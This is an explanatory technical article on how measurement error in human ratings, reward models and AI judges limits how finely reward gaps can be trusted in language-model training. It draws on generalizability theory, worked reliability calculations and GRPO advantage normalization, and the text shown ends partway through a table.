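# How Finely Reward Differences Can Be Trusted When Raters and Reward Models Are Noisy

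## What a reward score is and where its errors come from

A reward score is a number that rates a language model's answer to a prompt. In the later stages of training, the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Suppose a user asks how vaccines work, and two answers get 7.1 and 7.2. Training will push the model towards the second. If scoring the same text again can change its score by half a point, a gap of 0.1 is almost no evidence that the second answer is better. If rescoring changes the score by only a thousandth of a point, the scoring system reliably rates the second answer higher, but that ranking could still be wrong.

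### How answers get their scores

The older way to produce a reward score starts with human judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first learn a reward function from these judgments and then use it to train a policy, which here is the language model. The reward function is usually a reward model, a neural network that learns from human preferences to give an answer a numerical score.

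Raters can grade a single answer, say from 1 to 5, but more commonly they see two answers and choose the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early work used eight points, which left no option for a tie. Developers then typically reduce the rating to a binary label before they train the reward model, so a slight preference for A and a strong one get the same label. The preferred answer may also be poor, since the rater only had to find it better than the other one.

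A newer route skips the fitted network and asks a language model directly. An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. The prompt may ask for one overall grade, or it may contain a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that the judge checks one at a time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric score as a weighted sum over criteria. *RAR^2* (2026), a paper on unreliable rubric verdicts, also divides by the total weight, which keeps prompts with long and short rubrics on one scale:

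$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $c_k(y)$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer $y$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. If some weights are negative, only the positive ones count in the denominator. With four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so one changed verdict moves it by a quarter of the range.

Developers now use rubrics to train large production models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from DeepSeek, describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks whose answers a program cannot easily check. Instead, the policy itself judges the answers, using rubric-guided data, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer together.

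### Why only the gap means anything

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit the model by training the network to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ over all pairs, where $r_w$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_l$ is the score of the rejected one.

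For scores of 7.1 and 7.2, this formula predicts that about 525 of 1,000 comparisons would favour the second answer. That 52.5% describes randomness in the comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a model in which the preference probability is the chance that one answer's score exceeds the other's. The 52.5% does not measure confidence in the gap between the two scores, because the formula has no term for errors in the fitted network's estimates of $r_A$ or $r_B$.

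A predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a 7.2 on one prompt and a 6.0 on another are not comparable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". The zero point has to be set by convention, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets it by making all scores sum to zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between answers connected by similar training comparisons.

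A reward gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 only if the predicted probabilities match how often people really choose each answer, and nothing guarantees that they do. Once a network ranks all its training pairs correctly, it can lower its loss further just by scaling up every gap. Other kinds of score, such as a judge's grade out of ten, don't use this unit at all. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, recorded the scores of many models on the same data and found that the distributions varied widely. Models trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, gave large negative scores because their scores are sums of log-probabilities over the whole answer.

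Researchers who compare reward models therefore rescale the scores first. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) maps each model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1, while *DARC* (2026) subtracts the prompt's average score and divides by the spread. Rescaling puts the models in common units but doesn't show whether a gap is large. Researchers can judge that by comparing the gap with the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in a score.

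### What training does with a score

The simplest use of a reward score is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. A developer may show that answer to the user or save it as a training example. Lambert describes datasets that pair the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower one. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the top answer is chosen whether it leads by 0.001 or by 5.

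Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also uses the sizes of the gaps. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and a reward model scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, the number by which training strengthens or weakens it:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

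Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The division by the group's standard deviation is within-group normalization. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant without it:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

They objected that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the scores barely vary, such as very easy and very hard ones.

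If four answers score 7.1, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.2, their mean is 7.15 and their standard deviation is 0.05. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.05 and +0.05. Normalization then divides these by the standard deviation, which gives −1 and +1, the same advantages as for scores of 3, 9, 3 and 9. This division multiplies both the gaps between the scores and any errors in them by 20.

Both forms are in current use. *RISE-RL* (2026), a method for training on rubrics, keeps the division. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) leaves it out, after finding that removing it improved results by an average of 0.06 across tasks. An older method compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this method matches the undivided form up to a constant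 factor.

None of these formulas accounts for how reliable $r_i$ is. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing algorithms to some extent "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", although even PRM800K, which well-trained annotators labeled carefully, contains about 20% wrong labels.

### Where error enters

Error can get into a score at every step between the rater and the final number.

1. The rater's state. The same person may judge differently when tired, bored or hurried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and the design of the interface among the things that shift human judgments. Close pairs suffer most. Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers whose content is nearly the same, as an example of how noisy such data can be, and *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns reward models for video, blames forced choices between similar candidates for "subjective tie-breaking".

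2. Differences between raters. People bring different expertise and cultures, and they read the same instructions differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out.

3. The finite sample of preferences. A reward model typically learns from some hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than the language model itself saw. A different sample from the same raters would have produced a somewhat different reward model.

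4. The training seed, which sets the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had each of them score one short answer about who created Superman. The ten scores varied widely. Since the data were identical, the sample of preferences cannot explain that spread.

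5. Dropout and rounding. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and if it stays on during scoring, the same answer gets a new score each time. Computers also round after each addition, so processing an answer in a different batch can change the last digits. For a reward model that is normally trivial. For a judge that writes out its reasoning, a change in the last digits can occasionally tip one word, and after that word the rest of the argument.

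6. The judge's sampling. An AI judge draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so it can reach different verdicts on the same answer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three verdicts on each combination of prompt, answer and criterion. On a set of science questions, two verdicts agreed 95.2% of the time. On criteria that between 10% and 90% of the sampled answers passed, agreement was 86.0%. The second figure matters more for training, because a criterion that nearly every answer passes creates hardly any gaps.

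7. The judge's prompt, and the choice of judge. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, its formatting and the required form of output can all affect the scores. Changing the judge can change what the policy learns: in the experiments of *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series rewarded longer responses, and more of the trained policy's outputs ran into the length limit.

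### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Random error changes from one measurement to the next and averages out. If the errors are independent, the mean of 100 scores has a tenth of the error of a single score. Systematic error recurs with some feature of the answer or the rater, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Lambert's examples include preferences for long answers, certain formatting, particular opening words, and answers that flatter the user.

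A single score per answer cannot show how much of the variation is random. *RAR^2* gives the algebra for a yes-or-no criterion. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a given answer. The variance of the verdicts $v$ across answers then splits in two:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term comes from stable differences between answers and the second from the judge's inconsistency. If half the answers plainly meet a criterion and half plainly fail it, about half pass and the total variance is 0.25. The same is true if the criterion is so vague that the judge passes each answer with probability one half. Judging each answer a second time distinguishes the two cases, because the two verdicts always match on the clear criterion but match only half the time on the vague one.

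Repeated judgments can agree with each other and still be wrong, however, because a judge that overrates length is likely to overrate it again. *RAR^2* also tried greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling by having the judge always write its most probable next word. The judgments became more stable, but their agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what one repeats. Across Banerjee and colleagues' ten reward models, the effect of the seed is random and would average out. But if a developer trains a policy on one of the ten for thousands of steps, the error is systematic for that policy, because it recurs every time a similar answer comes up.

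Disagreement between people need not be error. One user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long, and both are right about what they want. Bradley–Terry cannot represent this because it assumes that who is rating makes no difference. Suppose 1,000 raters have no preference between answers A and B and choose at random, while for another pair, 500 raters firmly prefer A and 500 firmly prefer B. The formula assigns a gap of zero in both cases. Treating the answers as tied loses nothing in the first case, but in the second it hides a conflict that somebody ought to resolve. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two cases.

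Ghafouri and colleagues set out when it is fair to treat disagreement as mostly random error: raters must understand the question alike, hold stable views, and have an interface that records those views without distorting them. They think that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly qualify. For harder cases they distinguish four kinds of response:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference and answers anyway
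- preferences that the rater constructs on the spot
- artifacts of the measurement
- genuine preferences

A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which is reasonable to train on. If the choice instead depends on the order in which the options are shown, training on it teaches the policy nothing about quality. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency but won't be judging what the developer intended.

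How training should treat scores of 7.1 and 7.2 depends on this distinction. More measurements can resolve a gap that random error obscures, but correcting a systematic error requires a different way of measuring, and handling a real disagreement requires deciding whose judgment the score should represent.

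## Measurement theory: how large a gap must be before it can be trusted

Psychologists and exam boards faced this problem long before language models existed. A student who takes two versions of an exam usually gets two different marks, so anyone ranking students needs to know how much of the gap between two students' marks would remain if both took another version. The methods developed for exams apply to reward scores almost unchanged, with the answer in place of the student and the rater, reward model or AI judge in place of the exam.

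The oldest of these methods, classical test theory, splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average that endless repeats would give. Warneke, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *How much habituation is enough?*, list what the theory assumes: the two parts add, the error is random and independent of the true score, and the true score does not change between repeats. The variances then add as well, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

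$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

With a reliability of 0.25, a quarter of the variance in scores comes from stable differences between answers and three quarters comes from error.

The theory's weakness is that a single $E$ covers every source of error, so a developer who finds a large $E$ can't tell from it whether to hire more raters, reword the instructions or train more reward models.

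### From one error term to several

Generalizability theory divides measurement error by source. Lee Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on it in 1963. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981), a review, describes it as a theory of "the multifaceted errors of a behavioral measurement". The standard monograph followed in 1972, though most of the research for it was done in the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*). Later work relies heavily on Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*, which presents the approach as a liberalized form of classical test theory.

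In this theory, the developer first decides which measurements would be acceptable substitutes for one another. For example, the developer might accept a rating from any trained rater in a certain pool, made on any working day. Raters and days are then facets, meaning sources of variation in the measurement design, and all the acceptable combinations together form the universe. An answer's universe score is its average over that universe, and it takes the place of the true score. Because it depends on the developer's choice, the same medical answer can have one universe score if only doctors may rate it and another if students may rate it too.

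For answers to one prompt and a single facet, raters, the model is

$$X_{ar} = \mu + \nu_a + \nu_r + \nu_{ar,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average for the prompt, and $\nu_a$ is how far the universe score of answer $a$ lies above or below it. The term $\nu_r$ is the generosity or severity of rater $r$, which shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount. The last term, the residual, combines the rater's particular liking for this answer with chance. These two cannot be separated when each rater scores each answer only once. The variances of $\nu_a$, $\nu_r$ and the residual are called variance components and written $\sigma^2_a$, $\sigma^2_r$ and $\sigma^2_{ar,e}$.

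How much of this counts as error depends on which raters scored which answers. In a crossed design, the same raters score every answer, while in a nested design, each answer has its own raters. Suppose Anna is half a point harsher than Ben. If Anna scores both answers, her harshness lowers both scores equally and doesn't change the gap. If Anna scores one answer and Ben the other, the difference between the raters shifts the gap by half a point.

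Relative error consists of the components that can change the order or spacing of the answers. Absolute error also includes those that move all the scores up or down together. Averaging over $n$ raters divides both:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{ar,e}}{n} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_{ar,e}}{n}$$

Each kind of error has its own version of reliability. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error and the dependability coefficient uses absolute error:

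$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{\text{rel}}} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}}$$

$D$ can never be larger than $G$. $G$ is the right coefficient for a reward gap if the same raters or the same judge scored both answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so if a judge scores every answer in the group two points too high, the error cancels. If different people scored the two answers, or the developer compares a score with a fixed pass mark, $D$ is the right coefficient.

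Some facets do not vary in the universe the developer cares about. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, uses 419 pupils' texts that the same two raters scored on eight scales, including spelling, vocabulary and organization. The scales are a fixed facet, and contribute no sampling error, if they cover everything that makes a text good, but they are a random facet if they are eight of many that somebody could have written. Similarly, a rubric's criteria may be the developer's definition of a good answer or just one attempt at it. Treating a facet as fixed raises reliability even though the scores stay the same. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), includes a writing assessment whose generalizability coefficient is 0.74 when the writing tasks count as a sample and 0.88 when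 they count as fixed. The higher figure applies only to how well pupils do on those particular tasks.

### Estimate first, then choose the number of raters

Developers apply the theory in two stages. A generalizability study, or G study, collects scores in a design that varies every facet of interest and estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, then puts those components into the formulas above with different numbers of raters. The D study needs no new data, so the developer can compare designs without paying for more ratings and pick the cheapest one that is reliable enough.

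Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies both stages to AI judges using artificial data, so the true components are known in advance. Three language models scored 120 short written requests from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. The variance of the universe scores was 1.089. The largest source of error was disagreement among the models about which requests were better, at 0.154. Variation from run to run contributed 0.108, and the other components of relative error were smaller.

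In Kishore's D study, rerunning the same judge was the worst way to spend money on extra calls. One call per request gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.74, and five runs of the same judge with the same instructions raised it only to 0.78. Four calls spread over two models and two wordings gave 0.88. The variance components for real judges will differ, but the calculation is the same.

### The standard error and the smallest resolvable gap

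Reliability has no units, so a developer cannot compare it with a gap of 0.1. The standard error of measurement turns it back into points:

$$s = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores, and it has to come from the same scores as the reliability. The conversion matters because the standard error can be large even when reliability is high. *We need to talk about reliability* (Matheson, 2019) cites 0.9 as a conventional minimum for important decisions about individuals. At that level, the standard error is still almost a third of the standard deviation.

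A gap contains the errors of two scores. If they are independent and equally large, their variances add, so the typical error of the gap is $\sqrt{2} \times s$. With normally distributed errors, two equally good answers will show a gap of more than 1.96 times that amount in only 5% of measurements. This gives the smallest resolvable gap:

$$\text{smallest resolvable gap} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 2.77 \times s$$

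Medical researchers have used this formula for years to tell whether a patient has really changed between two tests. Matheson calls the result the smallest detectable difference, and Warneke and colleagues call it the minimal detectable change.

It is easy to leave out the $\sqrt{2}$ by mistake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is 1.58 points, and the chapter puts an interval of about 3.2 points on either side of each model's score. That interval suits a single score, but the threshold for a gap between two models, which includes the $\sqrt{2}$, is 4.4 points.

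Suppose that raters score the answers to one prompt, and that a G study gives an answer variance of 0.25, a rater variance of 0.10 and a residual of 0.75. The universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so they differ by less than half a point in about half of all pairs of answers. If a single rater scores both answers, the observed variance is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00 and the reliability is 0.25. The standard error is $1.00 \times \sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87, and the smallest resolvable gap is 2.40. The table repeats the calculation for more raters, all of whom score both answers.

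| Raters | Reliability | Standard error | Smallest resolvable gap | Chance that a true gap of 0.5 shows the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 2.40 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 97% |

If one rater scores one answer and a different rater scores the other, severity no longer cancels. The error variance becomes 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85, and the smallest resolvable gap rises from 2.40 to 2.56. The increase is modest because severity accounts for little of the error variance in this example. If the rater variance were 0.75, as large as the residual, the gap would be 3.39, and having the same person rate both answers would bring it back down to 2.40.

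The reliabilities in the table also follow from the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ scores from the reliability of one:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.25$ and $k = 5$ raters, the reliability of the average rating is 1.25/2, or about 0.63. Reaching 0.9 would take 27 raters. Halving the smallest resolvable gap takes four times as many raters. Resolving a gap of 0.5 takes about 23 raters, while telling apart scores of 7.1 and 7.2 takes about 576, which no developer will pay for on every pair of answers.

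### Differences between prompts must stay out

All these variances are for answers to a single prompt. Developers usually have a few answers to each of many prompts. If they compute one reliability for the whole set, the calculation counts differences between prompts as differences between answers, because some prompts get high scores and others get low ones whatever the answer.

Suppose the prompts' average scores have a variance of 2.00 and everything else stays as in the example. The pooled reliability of one rater is

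$$\frac{2.00 + 0.25}{2.00 + 0.25 + 0.75} = 0.75$$

That is three times the correct figure, although the rater is no better at telling apart two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison training uses. Matheson compares this to a bathroom scale. It will always show that a brick weighs more than a feather, but that doesn't mean it can detect small differences between bricks from the same factory.

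Pooling doesn't change the standard error if the developer uses the pooled reliability with the pooled standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.00}$, or 1.73, and $1.73 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.75}$ gives 0.87 again. But a developer who takes the pooled reliability of 0.75 from a report and combines it with the within-prompt standard deviation of 1.00 will get a standard error of 0.50 and a smallest resolvable gap of 1.39 instead of the correct 2.40.

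Psychologists know the same effect as the low reliability of difference scores. If two scores each have reliability $\rho$ and correlate with each other at $r$, the reliability of their difference is

$$\rho_{\text{diff}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

The ease of a prompt affects the scores of both answers to it, so in the pooled data the two scores correlate at 2.00/3.00, or 0.67. The formula gives the reliability of their difference as (0.75 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), which is 0.25 when the correlation is left unrounded. The difference is less reliable than either score because subtracting removes what the scores have in common but keeps the errors in both.

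Reliability also falls when the answers become more alike. If the answer variance drops from 0.25 to 0.05, one rater's reliability drops from 0.25 to 0.06 even if the rater's error is unchanged, while the smallest resolvable gap stays at 2.40. Matheson's method for applying one patient group's results to another assumes that the absolute error stays about the same while the spread of the patients changes. For a policy whose answers change during training, the standard error is likewise a better number to carry forward than reliability, although a developer should still check it on new answers.

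### What an unresolved gap still tells

A gap below the threshold is weak evidence, but it is not worthless. If the true gap is $d$, the probability that the observed gap has the right sign is

$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\, s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true gap of 0.5 and one rater, $d/(\sqrt{2}\,s)$ is 0.5/1.22, or 0.41, and $\Phi(0.41)$ is 66%. A coin would be right 50% of the time.

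If 1,000 pairs of answers each have a true gap of 0.5 and one rater scores each pair, about 660 of the observed gaps will favour the better answer. If the developer keeps only gaps larger than 2.40 in either direction, about 69 pairs remain, and nine of them favour the worse answer. All 69 observed gaps are at least 4.8 times as large as the true gap, because only a large error could have pushed them over the threshold. The filter raises the share of correct signs from 66% to 87%, but it discards 931 pairs that were informative when taken together. Statisticians call a gap in the wrong direction a sign error and an exaggerated gap a magnitude error, and Matheson warns that unreliable measurements make both more likely.

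The formula starts from the true gap, but the developer sees only the observed gap. To infer one from the other, the developer must know how large true gaps tend to be. In the example, an observed gap of exactly 2.40 from one rater has the right sign about 84% of the time, if universe scores and errors are both normally distributed. This is lower than the 97.5% one might expect because true gaps of that size are rare when universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so most observed gaps of 2.40 are largely error. This is also the reason to shrink observed gaps towards zero. With 20 raters, an observed gap at the threshold of 0.54 has the right sign 97% of the time.

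### Why 5%?

The 5% threshold is only a convention. Nothing changes abruptly at 1.96 standard errors, and Warneke and colleagues criticize researchers who accept whatever limits 1.96 standard deviations give. They want researchers to set the acceptable error in advance, based on the purpose of the measurement, for instance on the size of the change an experiment should be able to detect.

For reward gaps, the purpose can be put as a cost. Suppose that acting on a gap gains $b$ when the sign is right and loses $c$ when it is wrong, and that ignoring the gap costs nothing. Acting pays on average when

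$$P(\text{right sign}) > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a wrong push does as much harm as a right push does good, the cut-off is 50% and any gap is worth using. If a wrong push does four times as much harm, the cut-off is 80%, which corresponds to an observed gap of about 2.06 with one rater in the worked example. At nineteen times the harm, the cut-off is 95% and the observed gap must reach 4.03. The conventional threshold of 2.40 is right if a wrong push does about five times as much harm as a right push does good. With 20 raters, the conventional threshold fits a ratio of about 29, so the same 5% level implies a different ratio of harm to good when the number of raters changes.

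When each reward gap changes the model only slightly and the errors are independent across prompts, those errors do fairly little harm because they largely cancel. A looser cut-off for the size of the gap, or none, makes sense in that case. A stricter cut-off makes sense when the errors are not independent and so do not cancel, when a gap decides something once, such as which of two models to release, or when the worse answer could hurt someone.

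The 5% also applies only to a pair chosen before anyone saw the scores. A group of 64 answers, the size DeepSeekMath used, contains 2,016 pairs. If all 64 answers were equally good, about 100 of them would still have gaps above the threshold. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 4.7 standard errors, well above the threshold of 2.77. So a developer who builds a training pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group needs a much higher threshold than the formula gives.

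### Where the simple formulas fail

If the errors in two scores each have standard deviation $s$ and correlate at $r$, the variance of the gap's error is $2s^2(1 - r)$. A positive correlation therefore makes the gap more precise. For example, when the same severe rater scores both answers, the severity lowers both scores and cancels in the gap. A negative correlation makes the gap less precise, which can happen when a judge sees both answers together and marks one down for looking worse beside the other.

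When repeated scores of the same answer share an error, averaging stops helping. Suppose the residuals of different raters correlate at 0.2, perhaps because they all attended the same misleading training session. The error variance of the average then has a floor:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = 0.75 \times \left(0.2 + \frac{0.8}{n}\right)$$

The smallest resolvable gap is 1.18 for twenty raters with correlated errors, compared with 0.54 for twenty independent raters. The developer cannot resolve a smaller gap than five independent raters could, no matter how many correlated raters it hires.

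The Spearman–Brown formula assumes independent errors and can be badly wrong when they are correlated. It predicts that reliability in Kishore's data would rise from 0.74 for one call to 0.93 for five runs, but the D study gave 0.78. Each new run had a new sampling error, but the errors due to the model and the wording stayed the same. A developer who measured only the variation between runs would put the smallest resolvable gap for one call at 0.91 points on the five-point range, but it is 1.72 points when Kishore's other error components are included.

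**Error that varies along the scale.** A single standard error is an average, and some scores are more precise than others. Warneke and colleagues note that in many fields the error grows with the size of the measurement, so that one fixed threshold is too strict at one end and too lax at the other. If the two answers have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$, the threshold becomes

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

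Rubric scores near the maximum have smaller standard errors, but they don't separate good answers any better, because the ceiling compresses the differences between those answers along with the errors. Suppose an answer's score is the average of ten equally difficult yes-or-no criteria, each judged once. The standard error is 0.16 for an answer that passes each criterion with probability 0.5, and 0.07 for one that passes each with probability 0.95. In log-odds, the unit of Bradley–Terry scores, the second answer has the larger error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard error in log-odds as roughly one over the square root of the test's total information. In the simplest model, each criterion contributes $q(1-q)$ to that information, where $q$ is the probability of passing, so the standard errors are 0.63 and 1.45. When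 a policy passes every criterion almost every time, as Stanford AIMS Lab describe for benchmarks that have become too easy, overall reliability can be high even though the best answers can no longer be told apart.

Grades from 1 to 5 have a related problem: the step from 4 to 5 may be harder to earn than the step from 2 to 3, but averaging treats them as equal. The Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible with five or more roughly even categories. The alternative is a model that estimates where each rater sets the boundaries between grades.

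The components are themselves estimates, and too few repeats make them unreliable. The way to estimate a standard error with the least scoring is to have each of $m$ answers scored twice, square the difference within each pair, add up the squares, divide by $2m$ and take the square root, which gives $s$. With 100 answers, the true value will probably lie between 0.88 and 1.16 times the estimate. With one answer scored twice, it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, so two scores give almost no information about how noisy that particular answer is. Pooling over many answers gives a more precise estimate but hides the ones that are unusually hard to judge.

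The variance of a facet with only a few levels is estimated even less precisely, and adding more answers does not help. The variance in severity among Kishore's three judge models was estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If different models with different instructions scored the two answers, the smallest resolvable gap would be about 1.9 points at the bottom of that interval and 5.9 at the top, on a scale only five points long. This is another reason to have the same judge score both answers, since severity then doesn't matter.

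The variance due to a facet can't be estimated from just one level of that facet. Brennan calls this "the problem of one", as NCME notes. If a developer has trained only one reward model, the effect of its seed can't be separated from real differences between answers, and the reliability estimate is too high. Estimated variance components can also be negative, even though a true variance can't be. Analysts usually set negative estimates to zero, and a larger sample may remove the problem.

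A binary preference label always records a winner, so it shows no margin of error. If 60% of acceptable raters would prefer A, the label is wrong 40% of the time, and detecting this takes at least a second label from another rater. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that only repeated labels from the same rater can distinguish a stable preference from chance.

Each binary label also carries little information. Distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split at the 5% level takes about 96 labels. For scores of 7.1 and 7.2, where Bradley–Terry predicts a 52.5% preference, it takes more than 1,500. The normal approximation is poor for small panels. If five raters have no preference and choose at random, they will agree unanimously one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time, so a unanimous vote needs at least six raters to pass the 5% threshold.

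### Reliability is not validity

Scores can be reliable without measuring what the developer intends. If all acceptable raters overrate long answers, the extra points for length are part of the universe score and count as a stable difference between answers in generalizability theory.

Kishore built such a bias into the simulated data to see which checks would detect it. The judges, unlike the human raters, gave higher scores to longer responses. Averaged over three models and four wordings, the judges' scores had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and had almost the same mean. None of these checks revealed the bias, which appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between judge and human scores on length and found 0.23 extra points for each standard deviation of length. The bias even raised the judges' reliability, because their universe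 scores varied more than the humans' did (1.089 compared with 0.871) and part of that extra variation came from length.

Validity therefore needs its own evidence. Peh and colleagues follow a tradition that treats validity as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, then to scores on similar tasks, to real-world performance, and to a decision. Reliability supports only the step from the score to scores on similar tasks. The other steps need different checks, such as swapping the order of two answers to test whether a judge prefers whichever comes first.

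Adding raters can make matters worse when they share a bias. Suppose that, in the worked example, two answers are equally good but every rater gives the longer one 0.3 points too many. With one rater, the noise mostly hides the bias, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. With 20 raters it wins 86% of the time. With 100 raters the smallest resolvable gap falls to 0.24, which is less than the bias, and the longer answer wins 99% of the time.

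## Training theory: what optimization does with gaps that are mostly error

The simplest way to handle unreliable gaps is to train on all of them without adjustment. This can work well if the errors average zero for every answer and the training method does not divide the scores by their spread.

### The case for doing nothing

Write each observed score as $r_i = u_i + e_i$, where $u_i$ is the answer's universe score and $e_i$ is random error. The undivided form of GRPO changes the policy's parameters by

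$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the direction of parameter change that makes answer $i$ more likely. It depends on the answer and the policy but not on the score, so the errors enter the sum only as $(e_i - \bar e)\,s_i$, which averages zero if every $e_i$ does. The expected update is then the same as with error-free scores, and the errors only make individual updates vary more.

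In the worked example with one rater, a true gap of 0.5 is measured with a typical error of 1.22, so the observed gap has the right sign 66% of the time. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true gap of 0.5 in favour of the same habit, such as telling a patient when to see a doctor. The observed gaps add up to 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2. The chance that the total has the wrong sign is less than 1 in 40,000, even though no single gap can be measured reliably.

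Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove a version of this for models that recommend films, books and music. They train on Reddit requests that several people answered with their own suggestions. The standard method scores the model's list against one reply drawn at random. Most titles are suggested by only one person, so the choice of reply accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages on the film data. The proof shows that if the scale of the advantages is fixed, scoring against the average of all the replies gives the same expected update with equal or lower variance. By this argument, drawing a reply at random slows learning but doesn't change what the model learns on average.

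### Normalization gives every group the same weight

Within-group normalization breaks the argument because the standard deviation in the denominator also contains the errors. As with the earlier scores of 7.1 and 7.2, tiny gaps get the same advantages as large ones:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1, 7.1, 7.2, 7.0 | 0.07 | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 |
| 7.1, 7.1, 9.1, 5.1 | 1.41 | 0, 0, +1.41, −1.41 |

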